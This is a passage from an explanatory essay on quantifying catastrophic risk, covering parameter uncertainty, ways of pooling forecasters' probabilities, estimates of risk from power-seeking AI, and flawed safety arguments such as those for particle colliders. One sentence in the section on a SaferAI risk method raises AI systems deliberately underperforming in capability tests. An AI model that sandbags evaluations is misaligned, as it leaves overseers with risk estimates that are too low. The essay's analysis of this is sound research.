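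This effect occurs only if the uncertainty persists from year to year. If the risk were known to alternate between 0% and 2%, the total for the century would be 64%, almost the same as with a steady 1%. The effect also disappears if we count accidents that can happen repeatedly. The expected number over a century is one whether the annual rate is known to be 1% or is equally likely to be 0% or 2%.

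Using the mean of an uncertain annual probability causes only a small error when the total risk is low. Hellman's figures for a war between Russia and the United States ran from 0.02% to 0.5% a year. If those two values were equally likely, the correct chance of war over a century would be 21%, and using their mean would give 23%.

### "Dissolving" the risk from AI

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the economist Froolow's entry in a 2022 essay contest, argued that people greatly overestimate the risk from AI because they neglect parameter uncertainty. The philanthropic Future Fund, which ran the contest, had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented.

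Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's steps by removing the 2070 deadline, assuming that AGI had been invented and adding a step to exclude deliberate misuse. The survey gave these averages, with each step conditional on the earlier ones:

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
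|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
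| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

He then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one answer to each of the six questions at random, usually from six different people, and multiplied the answers. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline estimate, 1.6%, is the *geometric mean of odds* across the runs. To calculate it, he converted each run's probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplied the odds together, took the 5,000th root and converted the result back to a probability.

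Froolow explains that the results are low because high and low answers do not cancel out when multiplied. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth and final step cannot raise that figure even if it is certain. He concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The mechanism makes the results lopsided without lowering their arithmetic mean, which was about 9.6% in the same simulation. Because the computer drew the six answers independently, this mean had to be close to the product of the arithmetic means for the six questions. When a reader asked Froolow to calculate that product, he got 9.74% and attributed the small difference to missing survey answers. The simulation showed the spread of the results but wasn't needed to find their mean.

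If each run is an equally likely candidate for the true risk, the chance of catastrophe is 9.6%. It cannot be 1.6%, because the 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

Another reader illustrated the problem with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chance, and you win only if both land heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and you would win 25% of such games on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would turn down a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even though that bet gains $5 on average.

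Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, which is a separate question from how to act on one's own uncertainty. He accepted that there was also a case for the arithmetic mean, but said he cared more about the distribution than about any average. He compared the problem to a house whose wiring is either faulty, with a 50% chance of fire each year, or sound, with a 1% chance. An owner who knows only that the average risk is 10% would benefit from finding out who did the wiring, because the two cases call for different precautions.

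That is a good reason to investigate, but it depends on the survey measuring how likely each kind of world is. One respondent might answer 50% because they think success depends on future events that could go either way. Another might answer 50% because they think the technical problem is either easy or nearly impossible, and nobody knows which. The survey records the same number for both, although only the second respondent believes that there are distinct low-risk and high-risk worlds. Froolow's claim that the risk is probably below 3% is therefore better supported as a description of his simulation than of the world.

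### What mixing the answers does

The simulation also drew the answer for each step separately, so a single run could mix different people's answers. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a computer picks each step's answer at random from either forecaster, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most runs include at least one 10%.

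Froolow acknowledged that correlated answers were the greatest weakness of his method. He found some correlation in the survey, mostly involving one question, and thought it was too weak to change his conclusion. He also calculated the results with each respondent's six answers kept together:

| Average | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
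| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

He considered the differences between the columns modest for a question on which people disagree by factors of ten or more. But keeping the answers together and taking the arithmetic mean gives 17.3%, almost 11 times his headline figure and close to the Future Fund's 15%. Nearly all of the apparent reduction in risk came from mixing the answers and the choice of average.

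A few extreme answers also had a large effect on the headline estimate. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Other readers objected that the survey could have led respondents into the multiple-stage fallacy, and that a model with several routes to disaster would have produced much higher estimates. Froolow answered that Carlsmith's was the only published model he had found with a probability for every step, and that critics should publish their own. Merging some steps to shorten the model hardly changed the headline estimate, although fewer runs gave a very low risk.

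### The comparison with alien civilisations

Froolow took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The Fermi paradox is that many calculations predict a large number of alien civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. These calculations multiply several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. Sandberg and his co-authors took estimates of each factor from the literature and combined them at random. Because some factors are uncertain by many powers of ten, the average number of civilisations can be large even if there is a substantial chance that we are alone.

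The writer Scott Alexander explained the argument of "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" with a coin. Suppose God tosses it and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, but none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion, yet there is a 50% chance that no alien civilisations exist. Someone who treated 5 billion as the known number would be astonished to see none.

In that problem, the mean is a number of civilisations, but we want the chance that there are none. In Froolow's simulation, each run already gives a probability of AI catastrophe, so the average across runs is the overall probability. If God's coin set the risk of catastrophe at either 3% or 33%, the risk before anyone saw the coin would be 18%. The argument about aliens therefore does not show that uncertainty makes an AI catastrophe less likely.

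### Sampling one expert at a time

A simulation can include parameter uncertainty without mixing people's beliefs. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and tested mainly on cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They then compare the risk with and without help from AI.

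Experts estimate these inputs separately, discuss their answers and revise them. For each input, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each set of answers. For probabilities they use a *beta distribution*, which always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attacks, they use a related curve whose mean depends on its lower limit a, its most likely value m and its upper limit b:

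mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the limits were 1 and 33 attacks a year and the most likely number was 2, the mean would be 7. An analyst who used the most likely number as the mean would understate the expected damage by more than a factor of three.

At the start of each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability. It then draws every input from that expert's distributions and calculates the total, so it never combines a pessimist's estimate for one step with an optimist's estimate for the next. For the two forecasters who gave 10% and 99% for every step, this method would keep the mean at 47%.

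Keeping experts separate preserves the disagreements between them, but one expert can also have doubts that affect several inputs. For example, an expert may not know how skilled the attackers are, and greater skill would make every step easier. Murray and colleagues can represent this by adding a shared cause to the model and drawing its value first. They leave out some links, including the one between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people.

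Leaving out that link can make the estimate too low, as in the nuclear example, where provocations were both more frequent and more dangerous in tense years than in calm ones.

Murray and colleagues also warn that their distributions describe uncertainty about average values, not the full variation between attacks. The method therefore probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and they recommend modelling those separately.

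The quality of the inputs is harder to test. In one check, researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and the changes were large enough for him to notice. To save time, the researchers also ask a language model to play five experts. These simulated experts may disagree less than real ones would, because an error in the underlying model could affect all five.

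Evaluations of AI systems could introduce a similar shared error. The experts base their estimates on how well a system performs in tests, which may miss some of what it can do because the testers did not try hard enough or the system deliberately performed badly. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to affect the results more than any other input once they include it, because it would make the estimates too low in every scenario at once.

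## How should estimates from several forecasters be combined?

In the SaferAI method, each run of the simulation uses one expert chosen at random, so the average over many runs gives every expert's total the same weight. An *opinion pool* is the statistical term for any rule that combines several people's probabilities into one. The same answers can produce very different totals depending on which pool is used and at what stage of the calculation it is applied.

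### Linear and geometric pools

The *linear pool* is an ordinary weighted average. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define it for any event A as:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here P₁(A) is the first forecaster's probability for A, and w₁ is that forecaster's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

The *geometric pool* multiplies the forecasters' probabilities instead of adding them. For each outcome x in a partition:

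P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant c rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the only outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", c cancels when we divide one pooled probability by the other. This leaves the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, which is the average Froolow used to get 1.6%.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), imagine three epidemiologists who give polio a 20%, 60% and 70% chance of being eradicated by 2030. With equal weights, the linear pool is 50% and the geometric pool is 49%, so the choice between them hardly matters. But if three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the linear pool is 3.7% and the geometric pool is 1.0%. The choice of pool matters most when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, as estimates of catastrophic risk often do.

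### Averaging before or after multiplying

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and two forecasters each estimate the probability of the first step and the probability of the second if the first happens. Forecaster 1 gives 90% for both steps and forecaster 2 gives 10% for both. Their probabilities for the catastrophe are therefore 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If an analyst instead averages the forecasters' estimates for each step first, the result is 50% for both steps, and multiplying these gives 25%.

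The lower figure gives both forecasters equal weight on the second step. But that step matters only in futures where the first one has happened, and forecaster 1 expects nine times as many of those. The analyst can correct for this by weighting each forecaster's second answer by their first:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 gives 41% again. These are the same figures as for the fragile and robust worlds, with a forecaster in place of each world. If the first step happens, it is evidence for the forecaster who expected it. In a longer chain, each forecaster's weight at any step is their original weight times the product of the probabilities they gave for the earlier steps.

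Averaging step by step can also make the total too high. If forecaster 1 gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and forecaster 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both put the total at 9%. Averaging each step first gives 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 25%.

In both examples, 25% would be the right answer if knowing who was right about one step told us nothing about who was right about the other. An analyst might believe this if engineers judged a technical step and diplomats judged a political one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, study a related approach in which the group first pools its probabilities for certain "basic" events, then uses them to constrain the rest. But when the same people judge every step, their general optimism or pessimism probably affects all their answers, so multiplying each person's answers before averaging is safer.

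### Grouping before or after averaging

The earlier proof that grouping leaves the total unchanged was about a single set of probabilities. With several forecasters, grouping can change the total. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% but disagree about the likely route:

| | Route A | Route B | No catastrophe | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
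| Forecaster 2 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Geometric pool of the three outcomes | 3.125% | 3.125% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Geometric pool after grouping the routes | | | 90% | 10% |

The geometric mean of 9% and 1% is 3%, so the geometric pool starts with 3%, 3% and 90%. These add up to 96%, and dividing by 0.96 gives the figures in the table. The geometric pool lowers the probability of each route because the forecasters disagree about it, but they no longer disagree when the analyst groups the routes. If each forecaster had instead given all 10% to a different route and zero to the other, the geometric pool of the three outcomes would put the risk of catastrophe at zero.

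As long as "no catastrophe" stays a single branch, listing more routes to catastrophe can lower the geometric pool's total probability of catastrophe but never raise it. But in the experiments on support theory, naming more parts usually raised people's estimates. An analyst who asks for a detailed list of routes and then pools the estimates geometrically could introduce two errors in opposite directions, with no reason to expect them to cancel.

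The linear pool has *consistency under grouping*, which means that merging branches and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then merging. The statistician Kevin McConway called this the marginalization property. As Dietrich and List explain, he proved in 1981 that a rule has this property only if the pooled probability of each event depends solely on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. If there are more than two possible outcomes, a rule that also preserves unanimous opinions must be a linear pool.

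Such a rule is hard to manipulate. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, someone who sets the questions cannot change the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. But the rule also requires each forecaster's weight to be the same on every question, which is awkward for a panel of specialists. Suppose an AI specialist gives an AI catastrophe 10%, a pandemic 1% and neither 89%, while a biosecurity specialist gives 2%, 5% and 93%. If we use each specialist's estimate for their own subject and average their estimates for "neither", we get 10%, 5% and 91%, which add up to 106%.

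Dietrich and List also question whether the property is always desirable. They see no reason why the group's probability of "snow or wind" should ignore what each member thinks about snow and wind separately. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) raises a similar objection. In its example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks Nixon probably is an extraterrestrial, the man has good reason to ignore that professor on both questions. He would lose this information if he grouped the answers by state before deciding how much weight to give each professor. The objection is sound as a point about choosing the weights, but once they are fixed, it gives no reason for the total to change when routes are merged.

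### Updating before or after averaging

The geometric pool has a different advantage. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and 50%, and both then learn of a warning sign that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each multiplies their odds by nine, which raises their probabilities to 50% and 90%.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
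|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 79% | 70% |
| Geometric pool | 75% | 75% |

With the geometric pool, updating each forecast on shared evidence and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*. It holds because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which multiplies the geometric mean of the odds by that factor too. With more than two outcomes, the same argument applies to the ratio between the probabilities of any two of them. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that the weights must add up to 1 for the property to hold. If they added up to 2, for example, the pool would count the shared evidence twice.

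The linear pool fails the test because it keeps the old weights. Suppose the warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The first forecaster would have given the sign an 18% chance of appearing, and the second 50%. If the analyst changes the weights in proportion to those chances, to 26% and 74%, the average of the updated forecasts is 79%, the same result as pooling first and then updating. The same correction recovered the 41% figure in the two-step chain, where the first step was the shared evidence.

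That chain shows how each pool goes wrong. It can stop at the first step, stop at the second or run to the end. Forecaster 1 gives these outcomes probabilities of 10%, 9% and 81%, and forecaster 2 gives them 90%, 9% and 1%.

| | First step happens | Second step, if the first happens | Both steps happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of the three outcomes | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| Geometric pool of the three outcomes | 37.5% | 50% | 18.75% |
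| Either pool, applied to each step separately | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Pooling each step separately gives 50% for both steps, whether the pooling is linear or geometric. Linear pooling of the outcomes also gives 50% for the first step, but a different figure for the second, because learning that the first step has happened should change the forecasters' weights. Geometric pooling of the outcomes gives 50% for the second step but not for the first, because "the first step happens" combines two outcomes, and grouping outcomes before pooling changes the geometric result. Pooling only the forecasters' totals of 81% and 1% geometrically gives 17%.

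### Why no useful rule has both properties

Only linear pools are consistent under grouping and also respect unanimous opinions. A linear pool that gives weight to two or more forecasters fails the updating test whenever they disagree about how likely the new evidence was, as they did about the warning sign. The only linear pools that pass give all the weight to one forecaster. According to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), Christian Genest proved in 1984 that no rule can be consistent under grouping, pass the updating test and respect unanimity without letting one forecaster determine the result.

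*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) credits Genest with showing that the geometric pool respects unanimity and is consistent under updating. The geometric pool therefore does not have the grouping property.

Some statisticians doubt that the conflict matters. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dennis Lindley, and later Genest and James Zidek, argued that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one person's probabilities. This is a fair reply if the pool only summarises a survey, but it is less convincing if a government will act on the number, since its policy could then depend on whether an official listed one route or two.

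For a total built from many branches, failing the grouping test is the more serious problem. An analyst can correct a linear pool for new evidence by changing its weights, if the forecasters say how likely they thought the evidence was. A geometric pool has no comparable correction unless everyone agrees on a correct list of branches.

### The evidence for geometric pools and extremizing

The geometric pool has a good record on questions that have been settled. Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, combined more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. They took the geometric mean of the odds and *extremized* it, which means raising it to a power greater than 1 to move the result away from 50%. This method outperformed several common alternatives.

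The usual reason for extremizing is that forecasters have different private information. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10% and then find separate pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Each now estimates 25%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by three twice and reach even odds, or 50%. But the linear and geometric pools of the two forecasts are both still 25%.

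Extremizing away from 50% would make this answer worse. With a power of 1.5, it lowers 25% to 16%, because the formula treats any figure below 50% as evidence against the event. But these forecasters had moved up from 10%. The correct adjustment moves the pooled forecast further from their shared starting point, which is easy to estimate for elections but hard for the end of civilisation. Extremizing away from 50% can change small risks a lot. A power of 1.5 turns 5% into 1.2%, and 1% into 0.1%.

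Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for forecasters who share the same information, and multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities without averaging them, for forecasters with private information. They think linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as the best use of the group's evidence.

Jaime Sevilla, in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021), argued for the geometric mean as the default, partly because the linear pool barely responds to differences between very small probabilities. If one forecaster says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the linear pool only falls from 5.05% to 5.00%, while the geometric pool falls from 1.0% to 0.03%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the second forecaster can tell those two probabilities apart, but a serious weakness if they only meant "very unlikely".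 Nobody has a long enough record of one-in-a-million forecasts to show that they can make such distinctions.

Toby Ord was a prominent critic of Sevilla's proposal. A strong reason to prefer the linear pool is that it matches the average of the forecasters' expected losses. If a catastrophe would kill 1 billion people, forecasters who give it probabilities of 10% and 0.1% expect 100 million and 1 million deaths, an average of 50.5 million. The linear pool's 5.05% implies the same number, while the geometric pool's 1.0% implies only about 10 million. Someone who thinks that one of the forecasters has the right probability, but has no idea which, should use the higher figure, for the same reason that they should use the mean when a parameter is uncertain.

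The choice between the geometric and linear pools depends on why the forecasters disagree. The geometric pool makes sense if they all read the same evidence with errors that tend to be multiplicative, and the linear pool if they hold rival views of how the world works, one of which is roughly correct. Disagreements about catastrophic risk look more like the second case. The record from geopolitical forecasting is weak evidence about them because it comes from questions with fairly short horizons and known answers.

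### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) lists the twelve who agreed to publish their comments, nine of whom gave an exact probability for each of his six premises. The numbered columns are those premises: feasibility, incentives, the difficulty of building safe systems, large-scale damage, disempowerment and existential catastrophe.

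| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
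| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

The products range from about 1 in 5 million to more than 2 in 5. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, 20 of whom answered all six. Five ways of combining the numbers, with equal weights, give these results:

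| Method | Nine reviewers | Twenty superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the products | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| Median of the products | 3.5% | 0.14% |
| Geometric mean of the products' odds | 1.3% | 0% |
| Product of the means | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Product of the medians | 9.6% | 1.0% |

The mean of the reviewers' products, 11.2%, is twice the product of their means because reviewers who gave high answers to one premise tended to give high answers to others. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high answers to nearly every premise, and their products account for almost three-quarters of the 11.2%. Averaging the answers to each premise before multiplying discards the information about which answers came from the same person, as Froolow's simulation did with his survey.

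The product of the medians is misleading in the other direction. At 9.6%, it is higher than the products of six of the nine reviewers. Most reviewers doubted at least one premise strongly enough to lower their product, but they doubted different ones. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% to the first and fifth premises but only 10% to the fourth, while Garfinkel's lowest figure was 15%, for the third. Taking the median for each premise discards these low answers and leaves a set of moderate probabilities that no reviewer proposed.

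One reviewer can dominate either mean of the products. Without Thorstad, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.3% to 5.2%, while the ordinary mean would rise only from 11.2% to 12.6%. Without Kokotajlo, the ordinary mean would fall to 7.1%. The geometric mean is therefore very sensitive to how close the lowest answer is to zero, and the ordinary mean to how many people give high answers. The ordinary mean's weakness is less serious, because no single answer among nine can change the result by more than about 11 percentage points, whereas one answer close enough to zero can bring the geometric mean close to zero.

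Leaving out the three incomplete reviews also affects the result. One of them was by Soares, whose total was above 77%. The mean of all twelve reviewers' own totals is about 17%, and the median is about 3%. The reviewers were not a random sample of experts, so neither figure measures what experts in general believe.

Some reviewers did not fully trust their own products. In the discussion of the *Reviews*, Garfinkel wrote that his 0.4% surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the long chain might have biased him downwards. Kokotajlo gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason his real view was more pessimistic than his product. Pooling direct totals would include these second thoughts, but also whatever errors people make when judging a long chain as a whole.

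### The superforecasters' answers

The superforecasters' median product, 0.14%, is about a tenth of their mean product, because a few people account for nearly all of the mean. One product of 16% contributes more than half of it. The geometric pool is zero because any single zero makes it zero, and one forecaster's published probability for the fifth premise is 0.0%, which may be rounded. For the other 19 forecasters, the geometric pool is about 0.05% and the linear pool is 1.6%, roughly 30 times as high.

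Two of the superforecasters, when asked directly for the overall risk, gave totals far higher than the product of their six answers. One put the risk at 15%, although their answers multiply to 0.4%. The other said 5%, but their answers multiply to 0.007%. They may have included routes that bypass some of the premises, or misunderstood a question. A linear pool of direct totals would count these estimates in full, so an analyst should ask such forecasters what they meant before combining anything.

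After the first round, the superforecasters discussed the questions as a group, others joined them, and everyone could revise their forecasts in May 2023. The final medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. When asked directly for the total probability, the group gave a median of 1%. Both figures correctly summarize the group's answers, but without each person's final answers, nobody can tell how much of the fivefold gap comes from taking medians and how much from individuals whose totals did not match the product of their own six probabilities.

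The sixth premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a judgment about values. The superforecasters' median for it was 40%, far below Carlsmith's 95%. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith on this premise but accepts the other five medians would get an overall estimate of 0.5% instead of 0.2%. A decision-maker may want to pool forecasts of what will happen without also averaging the forecasters' opinions about how bad it would be.

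## What if the model is wrong or scenarios are missing?

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters gave very different probabilities for the same six premises. If the argument contains a mistake or leaves out a route to disaster, all estimates based on it share that flaw, and pooling them cannot remove it. Doubt about whether a model has the right structure is called *model uncertainty*, and it matters most when the model gives a very low probability.

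### The chance that an argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment will destroy the world at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The experts who wrote it may have made a mistake, and the chance of that is probably far greater than one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

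P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if it is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the report's calculation would barely change the total. Even if the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

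The same flaw would hardly affect a large estimate. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the total would be 9.99%. Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. Suppose somebody argues that the risk is 95%, but the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be only 10% if it were. The total is then 78%.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work contains errors:

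| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | about 88% |

They treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract papers only for errors that are important and easy to see. They use the hospital figures to suggest that risk assessments contain about one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

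They also separate three things that can go wrong. The *theory* may be inadequate, the *model* that applies the theory to the case may leave something out, or the *calculations* may contain a slip. Assuming that slips are equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written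 for metric ones.

Longer arguments have more places for an error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator, put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the same difficulty in *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It distinguishes a probability within the argument from a probability somebody assigns to the whole argument. Confidence in the conclusion could fall towards zero in a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks that relies on independent claims all being true.

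A developer can make a stronger safety claim while having less confidence in the argument for it. Suppose the risk is one in a billion according to one argument, which has a 1% chance of being flawed, and one in a million according to another, which has a 0.01% chance. If the risk is 0.1% when either argument is flawed, the total risks are about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 900,000, so the more modest claim gives better grounds for thinking the system is safe.

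### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, some critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this in a safety analysis. Several theories imply that such a black hole would vanish almost at once. If it lasted, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped. If it lasted and could shed its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to grow, or similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

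Ord and colleagues asked how reliable this reasoning would have to be. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as settling the question, though further independent arguments could settle it. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

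CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, went ahead and no disaster followed, but that was the expected outcome whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

### The risk if the argument is flawed

The weak point of the method is P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for the LHC, and the total depends heavily on it. With a report that says one in a billion and a 0.1% chance of a flaw, the results are:

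| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Finding a flaw in a safety argument mostly returns the reader to what they would have believed without the argument. The flaw is not itself evidence of danger, so the missing number should be close to the risk estimated from all the other evidence. The risk that dropping a pencil will destroy the world is practically zero with or without a safety report. Ord and colleagues add that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A collider needs more thought because physicists can describe a mechanism, however unlikely.

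The word "flawed" must also mean the same thing in both factors of the second term. Most of the faulty statistical results in the table of error rates came from rounding or copying, and many such errors would not change a conclusion. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of containing an error, 1% of errors would overturn its conclusion, and the risk would be 0.1% if the conclusion were overturned. The second term is then about 1 in a million. An analyst who multiplied 10% by 0.1% would be treating every error as one that overturns the conclusion, and would get 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

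The conclusion of a flawed safety argument can still hold, as it did for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One argument for the collider's safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, since people exist only on planets that survived. When they corrected for this effect, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

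*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the LHC's safety assessment was wrong, and says that this chance must account for most of the upper bound on the risk. The figure is correct as an upper bound because P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the assessment is wrong, cannot exceed 1. It would be far too high as an estimate, since it would assume that every error in the assessment leads to the end of the world. The paper notes that a wrong assessment would not necessarily make the collider dangerous.

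A better way to reduce the second term is to add arguments that would fail for different reasons. If three arguments each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But a 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a false assumption raises this to at least 1 in 1,000. The third argument for the LHC's safety is valuable because it relies on observations of stars, so it still applies if the theory that black holes vanish is wrong.

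### Averaging over models

Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's risk estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the correct estimate is one in a million. The average is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's estimate.

This is an example of *model averaging*, which is the linear pool with models in place of forecasters. Each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one to use. If one model gives a catastrophe a probability of 10% and another gives it 0.001%, the average depends on the weights as follows:

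| Weight on the model that gives 0.001% | Average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% |

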